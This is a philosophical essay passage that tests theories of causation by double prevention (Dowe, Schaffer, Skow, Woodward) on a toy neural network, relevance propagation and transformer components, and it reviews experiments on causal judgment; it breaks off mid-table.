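A strict follower of Dowe or Fair would look for energy and charge in the chip that runs the network. A common format stores each number as 32 bits. The number 0 is 32 zeros, 1 is seven ones and 25 zeros, and 2 is a single one and 31 zeros, so a large activation need not contain more ones than a small activation. In the chip's logic, a bit is a voltage on a wire. A standard logic gate connects its output wire to the power supply for a one or to ground for a zero, and it holds both levels by the same means. A static memory cell consists of two inverters that feed each other, so one side is always high and the other low, and a stored zero is the mirror image of a stored one.

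When the chip computes the output of the example network, it reads the suppressor's 0 from memory and multiplies it by −1 in the same kind of circuit that multiplies the relay's 1 by 1. Multiplying by zero can use less energy because fewer wires change state, and some accelerators save more by skipping these multiplications. But such an accelerator first has to detect the zero, and the detecting circuit is in its state because of the releaser.

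So the releaser's physical connection to the output is as good as the driver's. One could also say that neither has the right kind of connection, because the charge on a gate's output wire comes from the power supply and the input only controls which way the gate switches. On either view, there is no difference in the physics of the chip that separates the releaser from the driver.

The conserved quantity theory also connects too much. An input with a weight of 0 goes through the same multiplier, and nobody would call it a cause of the output. Woodward made a similar objection using a billiard player who chalks the cue ball before it sinks the black. Causal processes and interactions link the chalking to the sinking, but the chalk is irrelevant to whether the black goes in. Dowe tried to repair the theory by adding a condition on how conserved quantities change along the chain, but the Stanford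 Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this covers even the chalk until someone translates "chalking a ball" into a statement about a conserved quantity. Translating "the releaser silenced the suppressor" would be harder, because the physical details would differ between chips running the same network.

### What a transformer might conserve

One could instead apply the theory to the computation itself and look for a quantity that the network's arithmetic conserves. Mueller finds causation as the transfer of a conserved quantity an appealing alternative to counterfactual theories, but leaves open what that quantity might be in a transformer. For older recurrent networks such as LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), Mueller suggests that it could be related to the vector that the network carries from one time step to the next, which components write to and erase from. But a quantity that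 a component can erase is not conserved in Dowe's sense.

Process theories are meant for cases like the releaser. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, argues that causal models account for causation between types of event and processes account for causation between particular events. The releaser's effect on one output in one run is causation between particular events.

John Norton, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, warns that a permissive choice of quantity risks "trivialization by the construction of artificial conserved quantities". With enough ingenuity, one can define a quantity that makes any process count as causal. A candidate therefore has to be a quantity that the system conserves as it runs, rather than one that an analyst defines so that the total stays constant. Momentum passes this test because a physicist can measure it separately for the baseball and the glass,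 and the measurements could have shown that the total was not conserved.

#### Contributions to the residual stream

Because a transformer's residual stream is a running sum, the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added. A contribution from the third layer is still a term in the sum at the thirtieth. This is close to Salmon's idea of transmission, because the network itself carries the term forward.

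The total is not constant, however. Suppose the stream holds 2 in some direction, one component adds 3, and a later one adds −3. The stream goes from 2 to 5 and back to 2, but nothing elsewhere lost 3 at the first step or gained 3 at the second. Similarly, a rock slows down when it breaks a window, but when an attention head copies information from one token's stream into another's, the first stream keeps all of it. Neither the additions nor the copying is an exchange in Dowe's sense.

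Contributions distinguish the driver from the releaser, since the releaser added nothing to the output's sum in the example network. But this distinction depends on what was added, not on conservation.

#### Relevance

Layer-wise relevance propagation comes with an explicit conservation law. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to divide an image classifier's score among the pixels. The method starts at the output, whose relevance is the score itself, and works backwards. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each of them added to its total. If unit *j* has relevance Rⱼ and total zⱼ, and receives activation xᵢ through weight wᵢⱼ, then its input *i* gets

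Rⱼ · xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ

from it. The shares add up to Rⱼ, apart from what goes to the bias and to a small number that some versions add to avoid dividing by zero. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* compares relevance to electric current, which obeys Kirchhoff's laws at every junction of a circuit, and *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) describes relevance as "neither created nor destroyed" on its way back to the input.

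The example network shows how this law affects the releaser. The driver stays at 1 throughout, and the suppressor's bias retains its share.

| Releaser's activation | Output | Relevance of driver | Relevance of releaser | Relevance of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The relevances add up to the output in every row. When the releaser is at 0.49, its relevance is almost as high as the driver's. At 0.5 it silences the suppressor completely and its relevance drops to zero, although the output hardly changes. The same discontinuity appeared in Hall's production when the releaser went from partly to fully effective. Physical quantities do not jump like this when a cause increases by 0.01.

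Bach and colleagues define the method by a set of constraints, with conservation as the main one. They point out that many different divisions of relevance satisfy these constraints, including some that make no sense. One of their examples gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so no input can count against it. They also offer a rule that weights positive and negative contributions separately, by factors the user chooses. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) notes that one common setting considers only positive weights, which leaves out suppression entirely while still conserving relevance.

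Keeping the total constant is harder in transformers. *Playing the Network Backward* explains that conservation is broken by both the softmax that sets the attention weights and the normalisation that rescales each token's numbers. Some methods restore it by treating the attention weights and the normalisation statistics as constants, which amounts to explaining a simpler network that matches the real one on the given input. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) shows that in some transformers the total is also wrong unless the embeddings that record each token's position get a share. *HiLRP* (2026), written for image models, enforces conservation at every step and adds a guard to stop normalisation from wiping out relevance in the deeper layers. *LIG* (2026) instead uses integrated gradients, whose contributions add up to the change in the output from a chosen baseline, and divides them by that change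 so that they sum to one.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the conservation law doesn't determine how relevance is divided among the inputs. A network multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24, and a standard rule splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the three inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. The total is 24 both times, and the two networks compute the same function. Setting any one of the inputs to zero changes the output by 24 in either network.

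A defender could reply that energy is also something physicists calculate, and that nobody sees it flow. But the conservation of energy rules things out. A collision in which the balls came away with more energy than they brought, with no other source for it, would refute the law. No behaviour of a network could refute the conservation of relevance, since the total comes out right whatever the network computes. That makes relevance the kind of artificial quantity that Norton warned about. (It is no objection that relevance runs backwards from the output. Dowe's definitions of process and interaction don't fix which end of a process is the cause either, and Dowe and Salmon get the direction from elsewhere.)

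#### Probability

At the end of a run, a language model uses a softmax to turn its logits into probabilities, which always sum to one. If only two tokens were possible, a component that cut one token's probability from 0.5 to 0.2 would raise the other's from 0.5 to 0.8. This is naturally described as moving 0.3 from one token to the other. On that description, a component that suppresses a rival token transfers probability to the target token, so a part much like the releaser would be a cause by transfer.

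The softmax is one of the model's own steps, so its probabilities sum to one whether or not anyone studies them. But it ensures this by dividing by the total. The logits have no fixed sum, and a component can lower one without affecting the rest. Similarly, if a bakery burns down, every other bakery in town has a larger share of the remaining bread sales, even if none of them sells more bread. With more than two tokens, the probability a rival token loses goes to all the others in proportion to the probability they already had, and no particular route leads from the rival to the target. A softmax's outputs sum to one even when there is nothing to transfer. You et al. observe that when all the scores going into an attention softmax are equal, it still gives equal nonzero weights, which reflect a default and carry no evidence from the input.

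Within a single run, the rival also never has the 0.3 of probability that it supposedly transfers. The model applies the final softmax once and gives the rival 0.2. The rival gets 0.5 in a different run, in which the suppressing component is inactive. The supposed transfer is therefore a comparison between what happened and what would have happened, which is a form of dependence. Dowe and Salmon wanted to explain causation without such comparisons.

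Mueller also concludes that counterfactual theories remain the most workable for neural networks, where interventions are easy to carry out. The lack of a conserved quantity also creates a worse problem for process theories than any verdict on the releaser. If the computation conserves nothing of the right kind, it contains no causal processes by Dowe's definitions, and the driver is no more a cause of the output than the releaser. To keep the driver as a cause, a process theorist could drop conservation and ask only whether something a component added is still there at the end. That separates the driver from the releaser in the first run. But it is a rule about sums in networks, and it lacks the support from physics that was the reason for preferring conserved quantities to marks.

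## Schaffer's argument that causes can work by disconnection

In *Causation by Disconnection* (2000), Jonathan Schaffer argues that process theories fail even for guns, hearts and muscles. He claims that some ordinary causes have no physical connection to their effects, because all they do is remove something that was holding the effect back. These examples help answer the possible objection that a neural network is an unfair test of process theories, since Salmon and Dowe had things like baseballs and windows in mind.

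### Guns, hearts and muscles

Suppose someone presses a button and a bomb explodes. The button might send a current to the detonator. Or the detonator might have its own battery, and pressing the button might switch off a device that was blocking the battery's current. On a process theory, pressing the button caused the explosion only in the first case. Yet nobody would ask to see the wiring before deciding whether pressing the button caused the explosion.

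Schaffer also gives common cases, so his argument does not depend on the odd bomb. When a bullet pierces someone's heart, the heart stops pumping oxygenated blood to the brain, and the brain cells die for lack of oxygen. The wound ends the flow that was keeping the cells alive, but nothing passes from the wound to the brain.

In a gun that is ready to fire, a compressed spring pushes on the hammer, and a catch called the sear holds the hammer back. Pulling the trigger moves the sear out of the way. The finger's energy goes into moving the sear, and the energy that fires the cartridge was already in the spring.

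A muscle fibre contracts when the protein myosin binds to the protein actin and pulls on it. In a resting fibre, a third protein, tropomyosin, covers the places where myosin would bind. A nerve signal makes the fibre release calcium, which causes the tropomyosin to shift. The myosin, which already has the energy it needs, then binds and pulls. The example network has the same arrangement. The driver corresponds to the myosin, the suppressor to the tropomyosin, and the releaser to the nerve signal.

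Schaffer's first premise is that these are all cases of causation. The heart wound has the marks by which people usually recognise a cause. The victim would have lived if the bullet had missed. Anyone who saw the shot could have predicted the death, and a coroner would cite the wound to explain it. Somebody who wanted the victim dead had reason to aim at the heart, and a court would hold them responsible. The releaser has the same marks, except for responsibility. For example, someone who wants the output and knows that the driver is on can get it by switching on the releaser.

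The second premise is that no physical connection joins these causes to their effects. A critic could object that pulling a trigger jolts the whole gun, so a little of the finger's energy probably reaches the cartridge. But the cartridge would have fired without the jolt, and a theory that counts such traces as causal connections must also accept that chalking the cue ball caused the black to go in.

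If both premises are true, causation does not require a physical connection. The muscle fibre example makes this conclusion hard to avoid, because every voluntary movement depends on muscles. If nerve signals don't cause contractions, then nobody's decision to throw a rock has ever caused their arm to move. Even in Dowe's example of a rock thrown through a window, the chain from the decision to the hand contains a disconnection.

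### Absences and surroundings

Suppose a fibre has no tropomyosin. A nerve signal arrives, calcium spreads, and the myosin binds and pulls, just as in a normal fibre. But here the myosin would have pulled anyway, so the signal did not cause the contraction. Whether a signal causes a contraction therefore depends on something besides the signal, the contraction and the energy that drives it. Schaffer concludes that causation is extrinsic, meaning that it depends partly on surroundings. Hall responded to the same conflict by dividing causation into two relations, while Schaffer keeps one and gives up Intrinsicness.

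Schaffer also has to let absences be links in causal chains. The sear no longer being in the way links the trigger to the cartridge, and the lack of oxygen links the wound to the death. This is easier to accept if every absence can also be described as something positive. Taylor (2005), in *Unified and Dis-unified Analyses of Causation*, reports such a proposal from Schaffer, on which the absence of beer from a fridge is the fridge's being full of milk, grapes and air. In the example network, the suppressor's silence would then be its having the value 0, which is as definite a state as having the value 1.

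The difficulty is that a great many absences then count as causes, and the Queen's failure to water the flowers becomes a cause of their death along with the gardener's. Schaffer accepts this, holding that either all such absences are causes or none are, and says that people don't mention the Queen because nobody expected her to water the flowers. For a trained network, this means that every silent unit that would have blocked an output counts as a cause of that output, and a large model could have a huge number of such units. The releaser is active, unlike these units, but on Schaffer's view that does not make it more of a cause.

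### A process that depends on the cause

Schaffer does not conclude that causation is simply dependence. Schaffer's dissertation, *Causation and the Probabilities of Processes* (1999), sets out four kinds of case that cause trouble for simpler theories. Earlier examples illustrate all of them:

| Case | Makes the effect more likely? | Joined to it by a process? | A cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's rock, with Billy's right behind it | not necessarily | yes | yes |
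| Billy's rock, which arrives too late | yes | no | no |
| Billy's shooting down Enemy | yes | no | yes |
| Chalking the cue ball | no | yes | no |

Billy's late rock and his shot at Enemy have the same entries in the two middle columns, but only the shot is a cause, so no rule that uses only those columns can classify both correctly. Schaffer's solution, in the short version given in *Causation, influence, and effluence* (2001), is that C causes E if and only if an E-process, meaning an actual process that leads to E, depends on C.

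Suzy's throw is a cause because, without it, the window would have broken by a different process. The process that actually broke the window doesn't depend on Billy's rock. Suzy's bombing run depends on Billy's shot, but the black's going in doesn't depend on the chalk.

A case in the same paper shows why the process matters. Pam is locked in a room with one button, and Bob is in another with a vast switchboard. Vic is strapped to a chair and covered in electrodes. Pam presses her button, Bob just watches, and Vic is electrocuted. David Lewis's later theory defined causation by influence, meaning how much small changes to one event would change another. Bob could have altered the shock in countless ways, while Pam could only press or not press, so Bob's watching has far more influence than her pressing. But Pam caused the shock, because the process that produced it began when she pressed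 the button.

Schaffer's definition of a process also avoids the difficulty that Dowe's had with networks. A process is a sequence of events in which a fundamental law links each event to the next, and flows of energy and momentum are only the form that processes take in the actual world. If the network's arithmetic plays the part of the laws, the driver, the relay and the output form a process even though nothing is conserved. (Read strictly, "fundamental" would lead back to the physics of the chip.)

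### Does the process occur without the releaser?

When the driver and the releaser are both on, the process consists of a = 1, d = 1 and y = 1. Without the releaser, a and d are still 1 but y is 0, so the process no longer reaches the output. The process therefore depends on the releaser, which makes the releaser a cause.

This is slightly hasty, because without the releaser only the final event is missing, and the relay's contribution still arrives at the output unit. If the process stopped at that contribution, it would not depend on the releaser, and the releaser would not count as a cause on the hybrid account.

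Schaffer's definition excludes this reading, since a process for E is a chain of events that ends in E. Taylor likewise describes something outside the process, such as Billy's shot, as a "shield" that raises the chance of the process "running to completion". But on Schaffer's definition, whenever an effect depends on something, every process that ends in that effect depends on it too, so for the releaser the hybrid account adds nothing to the ordinary counterfactual test. The reference to processes makes a difference in cases like Suzy's rock, where the effect would have happened anyway.

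How much of a process depends on the cause varies from case to case. Until someone pulls the trigger, the spring does not move, so the whole sequence from spring to cartridge depends on the pull. Suzy would have flown part of her route without Billy's help. In the example network, only the last event depends on the releaser. One could change this by letting the suppressor act on the relay:

- relay: d = ReLU(a − s)
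- output: y = ReLU(d)

The output is the same as before for every setting of the driver and the releaser considered so far, but the relay is now also 0 when the releaser is off. The hybrid account counts the releaser as a cause in both networks. This seems right, since it is hard to see why the suppressor's position along the path should affect whether the releaser is a cause. The position does matter to a researcher who checks the relay to find out whether anything is suppressing the output, because the relay's activation would show this only in the altered network.

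The account also seems to give the right answer for t, the unit that excites both the releaser and the suppressor, since the process from driver to output occurs whether t is on or off. However, Taylor reports that Schaffer later lets causation run through a chain of such dependences, to handle cases in which a second escort would have shot down Enemy. This makes causation transitive, so t becomes a cause again, the result Hall wanted to avoid. Choi's *Causes and probability-raisers of processes* offers counterexamples to the account's central idea, that a process leading to the effect always depends on the cause, and concludes that the idea is misdirected.

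### Quasi-causation

Dowe agrees that no process joins the wound to the death but denies that the wound, strictly speaking, caused it. Preventions and omissions are quasi-causation, which Dowe defines by counterfactuals about real causation. A prevented B if A occurred and B did not, and there was some x such that

- A interacted causally with the process due to x, and
- if A had not occurred, x would have caused B.

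A's failure to occur quasi-caused B if some x caused B and A, had it occurred, would have prevented B by interacting with x.

Both definitions fit the example network. The suppressor's bias would have made it active if the releaser had not interfered, so the releaser prevented the suppressor's activity. The relay caused the output, and an active suppressor would have prevented the output by opposing the relay, so the suppressor's silence quasi-caused the output. Dowe calls this combination prevention by prevention. It has events at both ends and quasi-causal links in between.

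The definitions use the term "cause" but leave it undefined, so we can combine them with any theory of causation. This helps with networks, which contain no causal processes according to Dowe's own theory. If we take causation to be Hall's production, the driver is a cause of the output and the releaser is a quasi-cause.

Dowe grants quasi-causes nearly all the marks of causation. They can be means to an end, raise the chance of what follows, serve as evidence and figure in explanations. Arguably they track moral responsibility too. It is also often hard to tell causes from quasi-causes. Holding someone's head under water seems a clear case of causing death, but it works by keeping oxygen out. Dowe suggests that smoking may likewise lead to heart disease by preventing some normal process. So he thinks that when people say the wound caused the death, they are judging that it was either a cause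 or a quasi-cause.

Dowe compares intuitions about single cases to the intuition that the sun rises, which astronomy corrected. He also points out that these intuitions vary between cases that theories treat alike. People say that a person who held a woman's head under water caused her death, but not that someone caused the deaths of penguins by failing to fly to the Antarctic and stop a shark.

Schaffer answered these points in 2004. As Fazekas and Kampis report in *Turning Negative Causation Back to Positive*, in one of Dowe's examples a father fails to guard his child, who runs into the road and is hit. Dowe says the child's running was clearly the cause. Schaffer replies that this seems clear only to someone who already assumes that causes need physical connections. He argues that no event has just one cause, and that the running and the father's negligence were both partial causes. He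 adds that negative causation has all the central marks of causation, occurs in standard examples and is recognised in science, so the physical connection view is "a hasty generalization" from colliding billiard balls.

Schaffer's argument seems stronger. Astronomers had evidence that the sun does not rise that did not depend on accepting Copernicus, whereas Dowe's main reason for classifying the trigger pull as mere quasi-causation is that the conserved quantity theory implies it, and that theory is what the example challenges. Dowe also argues that quasi-causation explains why it sounds wrong to say that not throwing a rock caused a window not to break. But nothing happened in that case. In the gun and heart cases, there is an event at each end and the causal claim sounds ordinary, so this explanation doesn't apply.

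### Other defences of physical connection

Some philosophers accept this result. In 1971 Jerrold Aronson described a weight on a stretched spring held by a catch. Releasing the catch transfers nothing to the weight, and Aronson concluded that it does not cause the weight to accelerate. David Armstrong wrote in 1999 that omissions "are not part of the real driving force of nature". This position is consistent, but it also requires denying that pulling a trigger causes a gun to fire and that nerve signals cause muscles to contract.

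Mumford and Anjum (2009), in *Double Prevention and Powers*, try to justify the result with a theory on which causes are powers that pass from one thing to another. They represent powers as arrows that push towards or away from an outcome, and in the simplest case the sum of the arrows decides what happens. On this view, a plant dies of thirst because dry air keeps drawing moisture out of it and nothing counterbalances this any longer. The missing water does nothing. They write that "two failures of causation do not make a cause", since in double prevention one power fails to act because another was stopped.

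The output unit in the example network computes such a sum. With the releaser on, the relay's contribution is the only arrow left, and on this view the relay alone produces the outcome. That describes the sum correctly, but it leaves open whether removing an arrow can also cause the outcome.

Mumford and Anjum deny that double prevention is causation because of four consequences, largely the ones Hall drew from the bombing case: causation would be extrinsic, would have gaps, would involve absences, and could act at a distance. Their examples are billiard balls and Hall's bomber, where the distances can be large. The objection about distance doesn't apply to a gun, where the sear touches the hammer, or to a muscle, where the tropomyosin lies along the actin. The other three consequences remain, and one has to weigh them against denying that pulling a trigger causes a gun to fire. Mumford and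 Anjum don't discuss that example, and they say intuitions about double prevention are not firm.

Fazekas and Kampis defend the physical connection view while accepting that some negative claims are true. They argue that some of these claims are shorthand for positive ones. Physicists say that a "hole" in a semiconductor attracts electrons, but the hole is only a band of energy levels with one electron missing, and they could describe what that band does directly. Other negative claims come from comparing two positive stories. If John catches a billiard ball before it reaches the pocket, we can say that his catch caused the shot not to score only because we know what happens when nobody catches it. His catch belongs to one story and the scoring to the other, so no single causal sequence joins them.

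The second strategy fits the releaser well. We conclude that the releaser caused the output by comparing a run with the releaser and an output of 1 to a run with an active suppressor and an output of 0. But researchers make the same comparison for the driver when they test a network by switching parts off, so the need for two runs cannot show that a claim isn't about real causation. Fazekas and Kampis could reply that one can also follow the driver's effect through a single run. That is true, but the reply assumes that real causation consists in an unbroken path.

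Their own, more modest conclusion is that the existence of negative claims does not by itself refute the physical connection view. This seems right, since Schaffer's argument also needs the premise that such claims report genuine causation.

### Where the exchange stands

Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, distinguishes three positions on cases of this kind. Lewis and Schaffer count them as genuine causation, Beebee denies that they are, and Dowe and Hall give them a secondary status.

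Schaffer (2012) later applied the argument to the philosophy of law in *Disconnection and Responsibility*. The legal philosopher Michael Moore bases responsibility on causation but denies that absences can be causes. Schaffer objects that Moore therefore needs a second basis for responsibility to cover negligence, and has to deny that beheading someone causes their death.

Both sides of the dispute agree on where the energy in a gun or a muscle comes from, and on what would have happened without the trigger pull or the nerve signal. Dowe even grants that the distinction between causes and quasi-causes does not matter for practical purposes. So for a researcher who wants to control a network's output, it makes no difference whether Schaffer or Dowe is right about the releaser. A researcher who wants to know what the output is made of needs only to distinguish the driver from the releaser,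 and Schaffer can draw that distinction too, since the driver is part of the process and the releaser is not.

Schaffer and Dowe also assume that either all of these cases involve causation or none do. Schaffer counts both the trigger pull and the Queen's failure to water the flowers as causes, and Dowe counts neither. Most people would call the trigger pull a cause but not the Queen's failure, and both philosophers attribute that difference to what people know, expect or care about, rather than to a difference in causation.

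## Which cases of double prevention count as causation

Schaffer and Dowe each give one verdict on all cases of double prevention, but most people don't. Most people readily say that pulling a trigger causes a gun to fire, yet many hesitate to say that Billy's distant shot at Enemy caused Suzy's bombing. In *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, Skow (2023) argues that only some cases of double prevention are causation and that people are mostly right about which ones. In *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, Woodward (2006) argues that people hesitate when small changes in the circumstances would have broken the link between cause and effect.

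### Stopping a prevention before or after it starts

Until someone pulls the trigger, the sear is holding the spring back, and it may have done so for an hour. Enemy never got as far as holding Suzy back. Skow defines two kinds of double prevention to match:

- **Interrupting:** something has been holding back the process that leads to the effect, and the double preventer (such as the trigger pull) stops it from continuing.
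- **Blocking:** the double preventer stops a would-be preventer before it has begun to hold that process back.

Interrupting double prevention is causation, according to Skow, and blocking double prevention is not.

A case can involve an interruption and still be blocking. In a real case, the Skelton brothers were riding to another town to kill a man named Ross, and someone telegraphed a warning. Judge Tally sent a second telegram telling the operator not to deliver the first, and the brothers killed Ross. Tally interrupted the warning, but the warning was not yet preventing the killing. Skow has to take "preventing" in a strict sense, because in a loose sense a pilot miles out of range is already preventing the bombing, just as someone driving to the shop for eggs can truly say "I'm making an omelette". Skow accepts that some cases will be borderline.

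The first argument for the distinction is that it sorts the examples correctly. If two pillars are holding each other up and someone shoves one away, the shove causes the other to fall. April rain doesn't cause a June forest fire, and when the rain fell, the May lightning had not yet prevented anything. Schaffer's heart and muscle examples are also cases of interrupting, as is lactose inactivating a repressor in E. coli.

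In the lactose example, lactose can also inactivate a repressor molecule before it reaches the genes, which would be blocking. Skow would then have to say that lactose causes the cell to make the enzymes in one case but not the other, and it is hard to see why a biologist would care about that difference.

Skow adds a moral comparison, without putting much weight on it. Shoving a pillar so that another falls on someone's leg, which is interrupting, seems worse than intercepting a distant boulder that would have rolled into place and shielded them, which is blocking. Switching off a patient's life support is a problem for this comparison, because it is interrupting, yet many people regard it as letting the patient die. Skow replies that switching off the machines may be a cause of death and still be no worse than letting someone die, if it only returns the patient to the state they would have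 been in without the machines, and if leaving them in that state would have been permissible.

The second argument concerns the reasons Hall, Dowe and others gave for denying that double prevention is causation. Those reasons rely on three principles: causes are local, causation is transitive, and omissions are neither causes nor effects. Skow argues that only blocking conflicts with these principles.

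Billy can shoot down Enemy hundreds of miles from Suzy because Enemy has not yet attacked her and so could be anywhere. But something that is already holding a process back has to be in contact with it, as the sear is with the spring. Skow admits this is not a proof.

Suppose Suzy drops a branch above a bottle. Billy runs to catch it but trips, and the bottle breaks. His running caused the trip, so if the trip caused the breakage, transitivity makes his running a cause of the breakage too, which is absurd. The case becomes an interrupting one if Billy catches the branch first. Suppose he kicks a basketball as he runs, and it bounces off a tree and hits him just after the catch, making him drop the branch. His running then helped cause the branch to fall from his hands, so transitivity gives an acceptable answer. The same holds for t, the unit that excites both the releaser and the suppressor.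 If the releaser acted one step late, the suppressor would briefly switch the output off, and t would be a cause of the output coming back on.

The link between Billy's shot and the bombing seems to be an omission, Enemy's failure to attack. The sear, however, stops pushing, and Skow counts this as a positive event because stopping is a change.

Skow concedes that this argument directly supports only half of the thesis, namely that blocking is not causation. The argument also leaves out Hall's principle of Intrinsicness. Whether a nerve signal causes a contraction depends on whether the fibre contains tropomyosin, so interrupting cases satisfy that principle only if the tropomyosin counts as part of the process.

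### Dependence that would easily have failed

Woodward wants to explain why many people resist calling Billy's shot a cause of the bombing. A causal claim involves two counterfactuals:

1. If the cause occurred, the effect would occur.
2. If the cause did not occur, the effect would not occur.

When an effect depends on a cause, the effect would occur if the cause did, and would not occur if the cause did not. Either of these conditionals is sensitive if it would fail when other circumstances were slightly different, and Woodward thinks the sensitivity of the first matters more to people's judgments. In an example from David Lewis, he writes a strong letter of recommendation that gets someone a job. Other applicants end up in other towns, where they meet different partners and have children who would not otherwise have existed. Those children eventually die, so their deaths depend on the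 letter, but the chain could have broken if one evening in a bar had been slightly shorter. In contrast, if someone shoots a victim at point-blank range, only something extraordinary would prevent the death.

The bombing case is more like the letter case, because even with Enemy shot down, Suzy might have changed her mind or a second enemy fighter might have appeared. Woodward thinks people give particular weight to changes in human decisions. Halpern and Pearl suggested replacing Suzy and Enemy with preprogrammed drones, and predicted that people would then be less reluctant to call Billy a cause. Woodward thinks they are probably right. Lactose, by contrast, switches on the enzymes in almost any conditions the bacterium is likely to meet, because natural selection made the mechanism dependable, as human designers did with guns.

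Hall distinguishes two concepts of causation, while Woodward proposes one concept with two dimensions, dependence and sensitivity. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of humean bondage*, doubts that there is a single causal relation.

Skow offers a counterexample to Woodward. Suzy shoves one of two pillars and the other falls, but if she had not shoved it and the room had been very slightly warmer or cooler, someone else would have. "Had Suzy not shoved, the pillar would not have fallen" is therefore very sensitive, yet her shove is plainly a cause. The counterexample fails because "if Suzy shoves, the pillar will fall" is still stable, and Woodward says that a causal claim will seem unproblematic when this kind of counterfactual is stable and the other is not.

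A rusty gun that fires on one pull in a thousand is a better counterexample. If it fires, nobody doubts that the pull caused the shot, although the slightest difference in the rust would have jammed the gun. Woodward can reply that sensitivity is only one of several influences on people's judgments, which is all the 2006 paper claims. But then sensitivity alone cannot explain why people accept the trigger pull as a cause but hesitate over the escort.

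### What people say in experiments

Henne and O'Neill (2022), in *Double Prevention, Causal Judgments, and Counterfactuals*, describe the usual pattern of judgments. Mike accidentally knocks a bottle of beer. Jack is about to catch it when Peter accidentally bumps into him, and the beer spills. Philosophers and laypeople tend to say that Mike caused the spill and Peter did not. This fits Skow's view, since Peter stopped Jack before Jack had caught anything.

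Other studies found people more willing to call blocking causation. Lombrozo (2010), in *Causal–explanatory pluralism*, gave each of 64 people one of two stories. In one, Alice throws a juggling ball at a stereo's "on" button. Bob starts pulling out the power cord, Carol steps on it, and the music starts. In the other, an employee orders pens, a colleague tries to cancel the order, and a third person has already disabled cancellations. Participants rated how appropriate it was to say that each person caused the outcome, from 1 ("completely inappropriate") to 6 ("completely appropriate"). The average was 5.08 for Alice's role, 4.66 for double preventers like Carol, and 1.41 for Bob's role. The cord was still in the socket when Carol stepped on it, so by Skow's definition she was blocking.

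People judged Alice and Carol about equally when both acted on purpose, but rated Alice higher when both acted by accident. Lombrozo then tested 239 people on similar stories. About half read that the characters acted on purpose. The rest read versions in which, for example, Carol wants the music and decides to step on the cord, but is so nervous that she loses her balance and lands on it by chance. Double preventers' ratings averaged 4.59 in the first group and 3.88 in the second, while ratings for people in Alice's role hardly differed (4.94 and 4.75). Nearly all of this effect came from the story about the pens.

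A third experiment, with 192 people, had no human agents. In one scenario, a chemical makes a shrimp reflect ultraviolet light, a second would neutralise the first, and a third prevents this by binding to the second. The first chemical's average rating was 5.43 and the third's was 3.96. Some participants also learned that the shrimp had evolved to eat the foods containing the first and third chemicals, because reflecting the light helps it regulate its temperature. These participants rated the third chemical higher than the others did, but they did not rate the first chemical higher.

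The order of events is the same with or without a function, so Skow's distinction cannot explain that rise. The rise fits Woodward's view better, because an evolved arrangement is likely to be more dependable. Lombrozo's explanation is that people who think about goals mostly ask whether the outcome depended on something, while people who think about mechanisms also ask whether anything passed from one thing to the other.

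In *Revisiting Causal Pluralism*, Thanawala and Erb report two preregistered experiments, with 400 and 450 participants, that count against this explanation. Acting intentionally raised the ratings of the double preventer and of the person in Alice's role, and participants seemed to see the double preventer as connected to the outcome by a process. The order of events also affected the ratings. Quillien, O'Neill and Henne, in *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios*, reply that a counterfactual theory can explain the effect of order too.

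Wolff, Barbey and Hausknecht, in *For Want of a Nail* (2010), propose that an absence can be a cause when a force that was acting, or seemed about to act, goes away. This excludes the Queen's failure to water the flowers, because she was never going to water them. The researchers showed people animations of three cars, A, B and C, and asked them to choose the sentence that best described each animation. The table gives the percentage who chose "A caused C to cross the line" and the percentage who chose "A allowed C to cross the line".

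| Animation | Participants | "caused" | "allowed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hits B, which knocks C across the line | 30 | 90 | 7 |
| B is holding C at a standstill, and A pulls B away | 30 | 10 | 73 |
| B is pulling C back, and A pushes B | 30 | 27 | 70 |
| The same, with forces for which the theory predicts "caused" | 30 | 43 | 47 |
| The same as the previous row, in a later experiment | 36 | 6 | 75 |
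| A holds B on a rope, so that B cannot reach C | 36 | 0 | 72 |

The last row is a case of blocking, and the four above it are cases of interrupting. The last two rows come from the same experiment, and people described both animations in almost the same way. This counts against Skow, who assumes that people's judgments about double prevention are largely correct and therefore follow the distinction between blocking and interrupting. But the participants had to choose one sentence, and someone who prefers "allowed" may still accept "caused". The last two rows also show how unstable the answers were.

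Another of these experiments may explain why the gun seems so clear. When A let go of B and B drove across the line, 15% of 75 people said that the absence of A's influence "caused" the crossing, and 71% said "allowed". When B went on to push C across the line, 41% said "caused" and 36% said "allowed". The gun is like the second case, because its spring goes on to strike something after the trigger releases it.

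*Causal Pluralism in Philosophy* (2022) argues that the psychological evidence for two concepts of causation reflects differences in method. This worry seems reasonable here, because a rating scale and a choice between "caused" and "allowed" give very different impressions of the same kind of case.

### One forward pass

In a single run of the example network from input to output (a forward pass), if the driver and the releaser are both on, the suppressor never begins to hold the output back. By Skow's definition, the releaser is therefore blocking and does not cause the output. Skow supports this reading, writing that the usual neuron diagram of double prevention fits only blocking because the neuron that would have done the preventing never sends an inhibitory signal.

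The suppressor's bias resembles the sear in that both stay in place until something removes them, but the sear was pushing on the spring before the shot. The suppressor takes only one value in a forward pass, and its bias means only that it would have been active without the releaser. It may have been active on the previous input, but then it was holding back a different output. Skow's test depends on whether the suppressor was active earlier and, unlike Gallow's account, ignores default states.

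In some networks, activity does happen in a temporal order. Suppose the units in the example network update once per step, each using the values from the previous step. The driver stays on, and the relay, suppressor and output start at 0.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Releaser on from step 3:** c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
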